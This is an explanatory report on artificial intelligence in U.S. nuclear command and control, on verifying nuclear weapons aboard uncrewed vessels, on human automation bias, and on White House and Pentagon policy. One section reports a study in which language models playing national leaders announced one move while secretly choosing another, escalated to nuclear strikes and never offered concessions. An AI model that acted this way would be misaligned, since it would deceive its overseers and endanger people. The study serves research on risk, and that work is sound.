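# U.S. limits on AI in nuclear command and control, and the problem of verifying nuclear weapons on uncrewed systems

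## The basics of nuclear command, uncrewed systems and verification

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders to its forces. The United States designed most of its NC3 during the Cold War and is now replacing much of it. By some estimates, the network includes about 250 ground, space and airborne systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The Congressional Budget Office expects sustaining and modernising NC3 to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. As the United States replaces analogue equipment with digital, it is also introducing artificial intelligence (AI). The U.S. government says that a human will stay "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Congress has considered writing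 that policy into law.

Outside the command system, navies and air forces are acquiring uncrewed ships, aircraft and undersea vessels. Some of them could carry nuclear weapons, and an outsider has few ways to tell whether a given one does.

### From warning to launch

The most demanding case for NC3 is a large missile attack with little warning. A missile from Russian territory could arrive in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the U.S. coast in about half that time. If the president wants to fire back before the warheads land, detection, assessment, consultation, decision and launch must all happen within the flight time. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) reports that some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the facts and decide.

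Warning of a missile attack starts with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket launch. Ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere then track objects approaching over the Arctic, and an assessment system combines the readings. The United States looks for agreement between two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, a practice called dual phenomenology. A glint of sunlight that causes a false reading on an infrared sensor, for example, should not affect a radar.

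If the signs of an attack hold up, officers at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon begin a series of secure conferences, which Hays (2026) describes in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists. In the early calls, officers assess the sensor data. In a missile attack conference, they confirm the details of the launch and discuss response options with the president and senior advisers. In the last calls, they oversee the sending of orders. A false alarm should be caught early in this sequence. In 1979, an error with a training tape at NORAD, the U.S.-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, produced a false warning that got only as far as a threat assessment conference.

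The president then chooses what to do. A military aide who is always close by carries the "football", a case that reportedly holds prepared war plans. The president can pick one of these or, if time allows, ask U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear forces, to prepare another. The president can also wait. Bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and submarines at sea might survive an attack, so retaliation need not depend on a launch within minutes.

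The order is authenticated when the president gives it and again when crews receive it. To prove who is speaking, the president gives the Pentagon personal codes, reportedly from a card nicknamed the "biscuit". Officers turn the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order, and send it simultaneously by ultra-high-frequency radio, protected satellite links, and very-low-frequency transmissions from E-6B aircraft that trail long antennas. Very low frequencies penetrate seawater, so a submarine can receive the order without surfacing and giving away its position. Crews check the message against sealed authenticators, which are codes they already hold.

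To launch a nuclear weapon, two authorised people must each confirm the order and act on it, a requirement called the two-person rule. Under split-knowledge arrangements, no one knows enough to complete the critical arming or launch steps alone. Commanders can recall a bomber after take-off, but they cannot recall an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) or disable it in flight.

### Who decides, and what control has to guarantee

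The president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service treats this authority as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it largely to policy tradition, which the National Security Council first put in writing in 1948. Which view is right affects how far Congress may regulate the decision, since a statute can override custom more easily than the Constitution.

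Military leaders advise the president, but neither they nor Congress can overrule a president's order to launch nuclear weapons. General Mark Milley, while chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the chain of command. Officers have a duty to follow an order only if it is legal and comes from competent authority. The Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

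The president alone can order a launch but needs many other people to carry it out. The system must provide both positive control, the assurance that the weapons will always work when the president properly orders their use, and negative control, the assurance that they will never work otherwise. Specialists call this the "always/never rule", and its two requirements conflict. Every extra key, code or confirming officer makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but also adds a place where a valid order could stall, perhaps after an attack has already cut some of the links. Automation attracts planners because it could help carry out valid orders faster, but most of the worry about it concerns weapons being used without one.

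### In, on and out of the loop

The human role in an automated system is usually described by a person's place in its "loop" of sensing, choosing and acting. A human is in the loop when the system cannot act until a person makes or approves the choice, as with a remotely piloted drone that fires only after its pilot has selected the target and pressed the release. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as with a ship's air-defence gun in automatic mode, which fires at incoming missiles unless a sailor intervenes. A human is out of the loop when the system acts with nobody present to stop it, as with a naval mine set off by a passing hull.

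Terms such as "human in the loop" were first used for weapons that choose and attack targets. The Pentagon's 2012 definition, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), requires a human operator to select and authorise the engagement of "specific targets". A nuclear decision has many more steps, and a human can be involved in one but not the next. A president who orders a strike because of a warning produced by software alone is in the loop by any ordinary reading, even though nobody has checked the warning. The phrase is therefore of little use unless the speaker specifies which step it covers. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or limits on how states may use AI in nuclear operations.

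Rule-based automation follows instructions that programmers wrote in advance, such as to report a launch if a heat source of a certain brightness moves along a certain path. Missile early warning relies on this kind of software, with human operators validating the result, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology. Nuclear planners have historically preferred rule-based systems because the same input always gives the same output and an engineer can read the rule that produced it.

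In machine learning, engineers feed a program many example sensor recordings, often labeled with the right answer, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match. The trained program can detect patterns that nobody could have written down as a rule. But engineers cannot simply read its reasoning, which is spread across those numbers. The program may also fail on events unlike its examples, and no one has recordings of a real large-scale nuclear attack to train it on.

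Language models are machine-learning systems that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can summarise reports, answer questions and draft options. They commonly choose among likely words partly at random, so the same question may get different answers, whereas nuclear planners are used to much more repeatable behaviour. In September 2025 Mishra and Reiner still described the AI entering NC3 as narrow tools for specific functions, though they also saw STRATCOM becoming more open about wanting advanced AI.

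### Why an uncrewed platform is not just another missile

An ICBM also has nobody aboard, but few people regard that as a loss of human control. Its launch crew acts before the missile leaves the silo, and there are no decisions left to make during the flight, which lasts about half an hour.

A reusable uncrewed ship, aircraft or undersea vessel, by contrast, could leave base in peacetime with a nuclear weapon, patrol for hours or weeks, and return with the weapon unused. Throughout the patrol, the weapon would be away from base without anyone having ordered its use. If an order did come, onboard equipment would have to do some of what a crew does now: receive the message, confirm that it is genuine and release the weapon.

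A remote operator could take over part of this work, and two could preserve a version of the two-person rule. But the platform would still have to act on a signal, which an enemy could jam or try to imitate. Communication is harder under water, where Hays notes that even crewed missile submarines face persistent communication problems in combat. Negative control would also be weaker, because there would be no crew to resist if someone seized a vessel at sea with a warhead inside.

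The platform's load can also change. A U.S. ICBM in its silo carries only nuclear weapons, but a vessel that returns to port might carry conventional missiles on one patrol and nuclear ones on the next, which makes it dual-capable. An observer who knows what it carried last month does not know what it is carrying today.

### What inspectors can establish

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping a commitment. To verify the first U.S.-Soviet limits on strategic weapons, in 1972, each side relied entirely on national technical means, meaning its own satellites and other remote sensors. Satellites can count silos and submarines in port, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) traces how the two governments later accepted inspectors on their territory, first under the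 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and then under START I of 1991, whose inspection protocol ran to 74 pages.

The terms of a commitment determine what an inspector would have to prove about a ship. If a state declares that a nuclear weapon is present, the inspector must confirm that a particular object is one, while its owner tries to keep the design secret. If a state declares that no weapon is aboard, the inspector must search every space large enough to hold one, and the finding becomes less reliable once the ship sails. An agreement might instead restrict platforms that could carry a nuclear weapon. Inspectors would then examine launch tubes, weapons bays, wiring and storage, and their finding would hold until someone altered the vessel. Such an agreement would also restrict vessels that never carry a nuclear weapon.

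New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. Each side could make up to 18 on-site inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed strategic weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The visiting team picked one missile at short notice and counted its re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* says the hosts could cover the cones as long as the number remained evident. This let inspectors check the declared number without learning much about the warheads' design.

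The verification method required a missile of a known type at a known base, and a host who would open it for inspection. Neither condition is met when an uncrewed vessel is on patrol.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty that provided for inspections of U.S. and Russian strategic forces, expired on February 5, 2026. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* recounts that the two governments halted inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19, and that Russia suspended its part in inspections and data exchanges in February 2023. U.S. knowledge of Russian forces became less exact. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an official assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, the kind of uncertainty inspections were meant to reduce.

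In September 2025, Russia offered to keep to New START's central limits for another year, without verification. The United States let the treaty lapse without responding, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. There is now no legally binding limit on the two countries' deployed strategic weapons. The Trump administration wants a new treaty that includes both Russia and China.

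Nothing has replaced New START. On November 19, 2026, the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that their joint statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, adds that the leaders gave no time frame and announced no arms control talks.

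Reviving the old treaty would still leave part of the problem unsolved. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) lists an autonomous underwater system among the Russian weapons outside any arms control framework.

### What goes when the crew goes

Different experts usually study nuclear command and arms verification, in separate literatures, but uncrewed platforms connect the two subjects because a crew matters to both. In the present chain of command, the crew checks the order and applies the two-person rule, and its members are the last people who could notice that something is wrong. A crew also provides evidence of what a vessel carries, because sailors who guard and handle nuclear weapons need special training and follow special routines, and outsiders can watch for both. Removing the crew takes people out of the last step of command and eliminates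 many of these outward signs. Some signs would remain on shore, where people still have to store, guard and load the warhead, but once the vessel has left the pier, a nuclear-armed one may look the same as a conventional one.

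## Where AI enters nuclear command and how it can mislead people

A launch crew acts at the end of the chain of command, but most of the AI that U.S. officials have discussed would work much earlier, on the information that reaches commanders and the president, or on the links that carry their orders. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, Lin (2025) finds no serious proposal to let a computer decide on a launch. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said in 2024 that AI should inform leaders faster but never decide for them.

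Lin writes that there is no public information on how any country uses AI for a specific nuclear command task. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Shanahan is a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's first large AI programme. In the same month as Shanahan's paper, Mishra and Reiner described narrow AI tools as already in use in NC3. They count rule-based missile warning as AI, which explains part of the difference. But Cotton had told Congress in March 2025 that he saw opportunities to bring machine learning into the nuclear systems architecture, which is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's assessment.

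### Five uses and how their errors spread

Officials and analysts mostly discuss five uses.

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Infrared satellite data, radar returns | An alert and a predicted track | Warning officers, then the officials who brief the president |
| Intelligence fusion | Images, intercepted signals, reports | A picture of what an adversary is doing | Analysts and commanders |
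| Strike planning | Targets, available weapons, status of forces | Options with estimated effects | STRATCOM planners, then the president |
| Communications routing | Condition of each link, signs of jamming or intrusion | A path for the message | Network operators, or the software itself |
| Maintenance | Equipment readings, repair records | A forecast of which parts will fail | Maintenance crews |

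Early warning has the longest history of automation. By the 1970s, according to Hays, software was picking out missile plumes from the background in infrared satellite data. NORAD now also uses a newer tool, Pathfinder, to merge data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that operators previously had to view in separate systems. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick missile tracks out of clutter, and the military is exploring AI that would tell a missile from space debris or reflected sunlight.

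An error in early warning has the most serious consequences and leaves the least time to correct it. A false alert can start the series of secure conferences, where each new participant hears about it from another official and may mistake that official for a second source. Using AI to fuse sensor data could also weaken dual phenomenology, the cross-check between independent sensors. If one model combines the infrared and radar data into a single assessment, a flaw in the model affects how both are interpreted, and officers no longer have two separate assessments to compare.

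Intelligence fusion is furthest along in conventional forces. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, combines sensor data and helps to identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. The paper adds that U.S. Central Command reportedly used the system extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. For nuclear forces, officials have stated aims: Cotton wanted AI to process surveillance data, track the status of U.S. forces and, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, speed up data sharing with allies.

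Conventional systems can affect nuclear decisions without being part of NC3, because some of the same commanders read their output. Suppose an image classifier labels a convoy of fuel trucks as mobile missile launchers. An analyst includes the sighting in a summary sent to an ally, whose own assessment then seems to confirm it. By then, nobody may remember that the claim came from a classifier. Shanahan particularly worries about this route, since nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped their view of events. He wants people to explicitly disclose any use of generative AI, such as a language model, in assessments that support nuclear options.

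Strike planning tools are under development. In October 2024 Cotton said that STRATCOM was building "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes an example he gave a month later. If a president asked how to carry out an idea, Cotton would like to return with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. Hays describes a more ambitious possibility, software that would simulate an adversary's reactions to each option during the crisis.

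Planners have time to check such a tool's work in peacetime, but very little in a crisis. A wrong estimate of civilian deaths looks just as precise as a correct one. Omissions are even harder to notice, since a president who sees four options has no reason to ask about a fifth that the software discarded. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure could receive algorithm-generated lists of options that leave out creative human solutions.

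Using AI to route communications is mostly a proposal. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates U.S. bombers and ICBMs, told a 2025 symposium that AI should find the fastest and most secure path for a message from the national leadership to the forces that would fire. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency is separately developing software that defends networks on its own.

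Neuman argued that a human operator could not tell which of a hundred signal paths an enemy had compromised. He also said a human must stay in the loop because corrupted data would corrupt the AI's output. These claims are hard to reconcile, because an operator who cannot judge the paths can approve the software's choice but cannot really check it. The most likely harm from a routing error is a valid order that arrives late or never, which is a failure of positive control. The crew should still detect a forged order when they try to authenticate it. The United States now sends launch orders over several channels at once, which limits the damage from one bad path as long as the software does not reduce the number of channels.

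Maintenance is the least worrying of the five. Mishra and Reiner list predicting equipment failures among the existing uses of machine learning, and Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force has suggested using it to plan repairs and upgrades to NC3 systems. Most errors would be slow and visible, such as a mechanic removing a sound part or a part failing during a test. The main danger is a wrong forecast applied to a whole fleet, which could leave many missiles or radios with the same worn component.

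### Why most alarms would be false

A large nuclear attack is so rare that most alarms from even an excellent detector would be false. The following example uses hypothetical numbers.

Suppose a warning classifier examines events that might be attacks, including space launches, fires and glints of sunlight. One event in a million is an attack. The classifier flags 99.9% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless events, so most people would call it 99.9% accurate. In a million events, it will almost certainly flag the one attack, but it will also flag about 1,000 of the 999,999 harmless events, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

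Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.999 × 0.000001) / (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

The top line is the chance that an event is an attack and sets off the alarm. The bottom line is the chance of an alarm for any reason. If better software made false alarms ten times rarer, the chance that an alarm signaled a real attack would still be only about 1%.

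A second sensor helps much more if it fails for different reasons. In this example, each independent alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 999. The odds start at one to a million and rise to about one to a thousand after the first alarm, roughly even after the second, and about a thousand to one in favour of an attack after the third. But if the same faulty software processes the data from all three sensors, the second and third alarms may add nothing.

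The result also depends on what officers believed before the alarm. In a severe crisis, they might reasonably think an attack much more likely than one in a million. If they put the chance at one in a thousand, a single alarm from the same classifier raises it to 50%. But if their higher estimate came from a mistaken intelligence summary, they would take a false alarm far more seriously, even though the sensors were performing as before.

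Engineers cannot fully measure the accuracy of a real attack-warning classifier. Years of peacetime data would show how often it flags harmless events, but engineers have to rely on simulations to estimate how often it would catch an attack. They can usually reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence for an alert, but this also makes the classifier more likely to miss a real attack.

### What human doubt contributed in 1979 and 1983

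In November 1979, a training tape got into NORAD's computers and made them show a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and concluded that the attack was not real.

Lin argues that an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have reported a real attack. A realistic training tape contains the readings that a real attack would produce, so someone had to check other sources to find the error. The argument applies to software that receives its data from the contaminated computer, but software connected directly to each radar and satellite could have made the same comparison as the officers. The 1979 alarm is therefore a reason to preserve separate access to the sensor data, as well as people who think to use it.

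The Soviet response to a false alarm on September 26, 1983 depended more on one person's judgment. A new satellite warning system reported the launch of one U.S. ICBM and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that he did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, did not fully trust the new system, and had no confirmation of the launches from ground radars. Investigators eventually attributed the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

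Petrov's first reason came from general knowledge about war, which a classifier trained on infrared images would not have. In Bayesian terms, he started with a low estimate of the chance of such an attack, and one system's alarm was not enough to overcome it. He could have been wrong, and another officer might have passed the warning on.

A human check is valuable only if people can tell when the machine is wrong, and they can err by trusting it too little as well as too much. In 1988 the U.S. cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification of U.S. Patriot missile batteries helped cause two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz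 and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute these accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

### How often people follow bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good automated advice. Researchers have measured both in tasks that resemble military decisions, though not in nuclear command.

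Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest of these experiments, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. Horowitz and Kahn then gave them a recommendation that was right or wrong at random, and said it came from either an AI or a human analyst. Across both kinds of adviser, participants changed their answers 23% of the time.

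People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Their estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least AI background and 16% for those with the most. These figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure reliance rather than error.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 U.S. Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for practice scores and other differences, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

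Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment cannot establish that, because the cadets took part three years after the public did and the two groups differ in many ways besides training. The cadets were also more sensitive than the public to the adviser's quality. They changed their answers almost twice as often when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested as when it described the adviser as still in testing.

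The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion far more common than bias. That figure is probably inflated, because the 516 trials counted seem to include those in which a cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. With five easier rounds each and AI advice in about 44% of them, 236 cadets would produce roughly 520 trials before any such cases were excluded.

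*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a much less reassuring result. In simulated drone missions, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and participants could reconsider before deciding whether to fire a missile.

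When the robot disagreed, people reversed their judgment in 58% of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67% in the second (423 participants). After disagreement, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first and from 65% to 41% in the second. Agreement raised people's confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although the robot's answers were random.

The difference between the cadets and the drone participants is too large for counting methods alone to explain. A likely reason is that the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while the drone participants could no longer see the mark they were trying to remember. In nuclear command, a warning officer who can call a radar station is more like the cadets, while a president who hears a two-minute summary is more like the drone participants.

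None of the participants in these experiments was a serving nuclear officer or faced real consequences. They also worked alone, whereas a nuclear warning passes through many people, who might catch one another's mistakes or reinforce them. Even so, better software may not solve the problem. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. Operators of a warning classifier that is almost always right would get little practice at doubting it.

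### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The experiments above tested people who received simple advice. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study, examined what language models do when they make the decisions themselves. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Developers have since released successors to all three models.

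On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intended action and secretly chose its actual one, which could be different. The actions ranged from surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more severe one to simulate an accident, and informed only the side whose action it had changed.

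In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in limited strikes short of all-out war. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini deliberately chose it once, in a scenario about fear of a first strike. In the other two cases, a simulated accident turned an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into full nuclear war.

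The models almost never backed down. No model ever used any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. After a move at the nuclear level, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne cannot attribute the whole difference to time pressure.

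These percentages don't measure how likely a real government is to use nuclear weapons. The models were playing to win a game against an opponent, with no population to protect and no officers or allies to object. The instructions also encouraged risk by describing one leader as unpredictable and, in some scenarios, telling a model that its opportunity might not come again. Payne did not have people play the same games for comparison, but he cites an earlier study of a U.S.-China crisis in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. In any system that U.S. officials have described, a model would advise people, not command forces.

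The games are more useful as a warning about how to test such advisers. GPT-5.2 looked restrained until the scenario included a deadline, and a real missile warning comes with one. A planning tool that passed tests without a deadline might rank options differently in a crisis. The games also suggest checking whether a model ever offers a leader the option of making concessions.

### Whether the benefits justify the risks

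Supporters of AI in nuclear command point out that a president may have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a decision-support tool could help the president compare the military effects and civilian harm of different strikes more carefully than is possible now. It concedes that the decisions might still be worse than those of a president with many human advisers and hours to think.

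AI could also make attack warnings more reliable by filtering out more glints and debris before they alarm anyone. More resilient communications might help even more. A president who is confident that orders will get through after an attack has less reason to fire before the warheads land, and can more easily wait out a doubtful warning.

AI's promised gain in decision time is less certain. Software can help people assess a warning and prepare options faster, but it doesn't change a missile's flight time. The minutes saved give people more time to think only if procedures reserve them for that, and commanders might instead come to expect a faster answer. Some parts of the system are slow on purpose. Hays gives the example of permissive action links, the electronic locks on most U.S. nuclear weapons, whose designers wanted to leave time for a last human check.

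AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders are unlikely to defer to a machine, because politicians are confident in their own judgment and would not blindly follow advice that contradicted it. This is a good reply to the fear that a president would hand over the decision. But a self-confident president can still act on a false picture of events, and may do so more readily if it confirms an existing suspicion.

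Shanahan is mainly concerned with that false picture. He accepts that AI could improve warning and the safety of warheads, and he does not want to halt its adoption. But he thinks the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions, or of reducing human involvement in them, probably outweigh the benefits. One of his reasons is that small errors could combine as they pass between connected systems. Another is the spread of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks across networks with little supervision. He expects enforcing limits on an agent's actions to be much harder than directing it towards a task.

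A year later, in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), Shanahan said that progress in AI had made these risks worse. He expects the most serious risks to come from AI that shapes what commanders believe and speeds up their decisions, more than from AI with direct authority over weapons. The argument is plausible but hard to test. Shanahan himself says that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis, so neither he nor the supporters of AI can quantify the danger. He wants military and intelligence leaders to start detailed studies now on how AI in both conventional and nuclear systems could influence nuclear decisions, and to update those studies as AI advances.

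Lin prefers to judge each use separately. A use is lower-risk if little depends on it, commercial developers are pursuing the same application, and people have time to review the output. The risk is also lower if there are clear criteria for judging performance and if operators can isolate a failure and limit its effects.

By these standards, predicting which parts will fail is an easy case. Peacetime planning also does fairly well because staff can review the results, although the stakes are high. The same planning tool does much worse in a crisis, when there is little time for review. Message routing falls in between because engineers can test it thoroughly in exercises, but not against everything an enemy might do in a war. AI that judges whether an attack is under way does badly by almost every standard, because the stakes are highest, staff have only a few minutes for review, and there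 are no real attacks to test it on.

Lin adds that the danger from any of these tools depends on the nuclear forces they are used with. A false warning is most dangerous when a country plans to launch vulnerable missiles before they are destroyed. Without silo-based ICBMs, the United States would have less reason to act on a warning before confirming it, so the same software error would do less harm. Lin takes no position on whether the United States should give up these missiles.

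## What presidential and Pentagon policy forbids

Lin's criteria are advice, but the rules that U.S. officials must follow come largely from documents that the president or the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite. Two administrations have publicly promised to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. From October 2024, a written executive-branch policy also banned using AI to remove that human. A memorandum that President Donald Trump signed in June 2026 appears to have ended the ban, and it contains no nuclear clause.

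### The promise and its wording

The promise in its current form dates from the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, a public statement of U.S. nuclear policy. In the review, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, the administration said the United States would keep "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start and end the use of nuclear weapons.

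The policy covers much more than the president's decision itself. "Informing" includes the warnings and advice that reach the president beforehand, and "executing" includes the steps that follow. Its scope depends largely on which actions officials regard as critical. A warning officer's judgment that a missile track is real surely qualifies, but the software's filtering of the sensor data before the officer sees it might not.

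The Trump administration repeated the promise in May 2026 in its report to a review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), saying the United States would retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. The new wording may be weaker, although it looks broader because it drops the reference to critical actions. Under the 2022 wording, a human would be in the loop for every critical action, whereas under the 2026 wording one person somewhere in the process of informing the president might be enough.

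Military officers have described the limits differently. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who oversaw nuclear policy on the Air Force staff, told a 2025 symposium that a human, the president, would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, TWZ reported. His assurance covers only that decision. General Cotton's testimony to Congress that March, which Shanahan quotes, was broader but vaguer: AI "will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans".

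A new administration can replace a posture review. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, is already drafting a nuclear strategy that would give the president more options for using tactical nuclear weapons, according to an NBC News report relayed in *Pentagon Drafting New Nuclear Strategy To Expand Options for Tactical Nuclear Weapons* (DeCamp, 2026). It is not publicly known whether the strategy will repeat the human-in-the-loop sentence. More options would also mean more of the planning that Cotton wanted AI to speed up.

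### The ban that began in 2024

The strictest executive rule was in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which accompanied a Biden memorandum known as NSM-25. The framework listed uses of AI that agencies could not adopt, including removing a human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

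The wording came almost directly from the posture review, but it was now an order to agencies, including those outside the Pentagon such as the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy. An agency's chief AI officer could waive some of the framework's safeguards for up to a year at a time, but could not waive the list of banned uses.

The ban applied only to using AI "with the intent or purpose" of removing the human. A command could install a reliable warning tool and then, over several years, cut the staff who used to check the raw data. The command could argue that it had complied, since its officials may never have intended to remove a human from the loop. The ban was also easy to change, because the Deputies Committee of the National Security Council, made up of second-ranking officials from the main departments, could revise the framework at a meeting.

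Other parts of the framework dealt more directly with how AI can mislead people. Agencies could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers. This rule was weaker than the disclosure Shanahan wants, because an analyst who added a paragraph to an AI draft would arguably have been exempt. Agencies also could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff.

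The framework set further requirements for "high-impact" AI, which included any system whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security. Missile warning software seems to fit that definition. Agencies had to test such systems in realistic conditions, seek an independent evaluation where practicable, and take steps against automation bias.

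The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The memorandum doesn't name the framework, but officials wrote the framework to carry out a section of NSM-25. It therefore almost certainly counts as associated guidance, which would mean that its ban on removing the human has lapsed.

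Nothing in the memorandum contradicts the administration's promise, renewed the month before, that a machine will not decide on a launch. The loss of the surrounding safeguards may matter more, because no official had restated them. The memorandum ordered a new policy within 90 days on governing AI in national security systems, which could restore some of those safeguards. It also ordered a classified annex, which could contain a nuclear rule.

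### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Officials often cite Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), as evidence that humans control military AI. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official cites the directive to support the claim that an operator "has always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous systems.

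The directive contains no such rule and does not use the phrase "in the loop." It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and it sets conditions for developing and fielding one. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had already corrected the same mistake about the original 2012 version in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

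The directive requires that a weapon's design allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, but it doesn't define "appropriate". A commander might exercise judgment by choosing an area, a time and a type of target, and then let the weapon find its own targets within those limits. Under the definitions used for nuclear decisions, that commander would be on the loop at most.

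The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins. They check that the design allows for human judgment and that the weapon will complete its attack within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask an operator for instructions. Testing plans must be in place, and lawyers must have done a first review.

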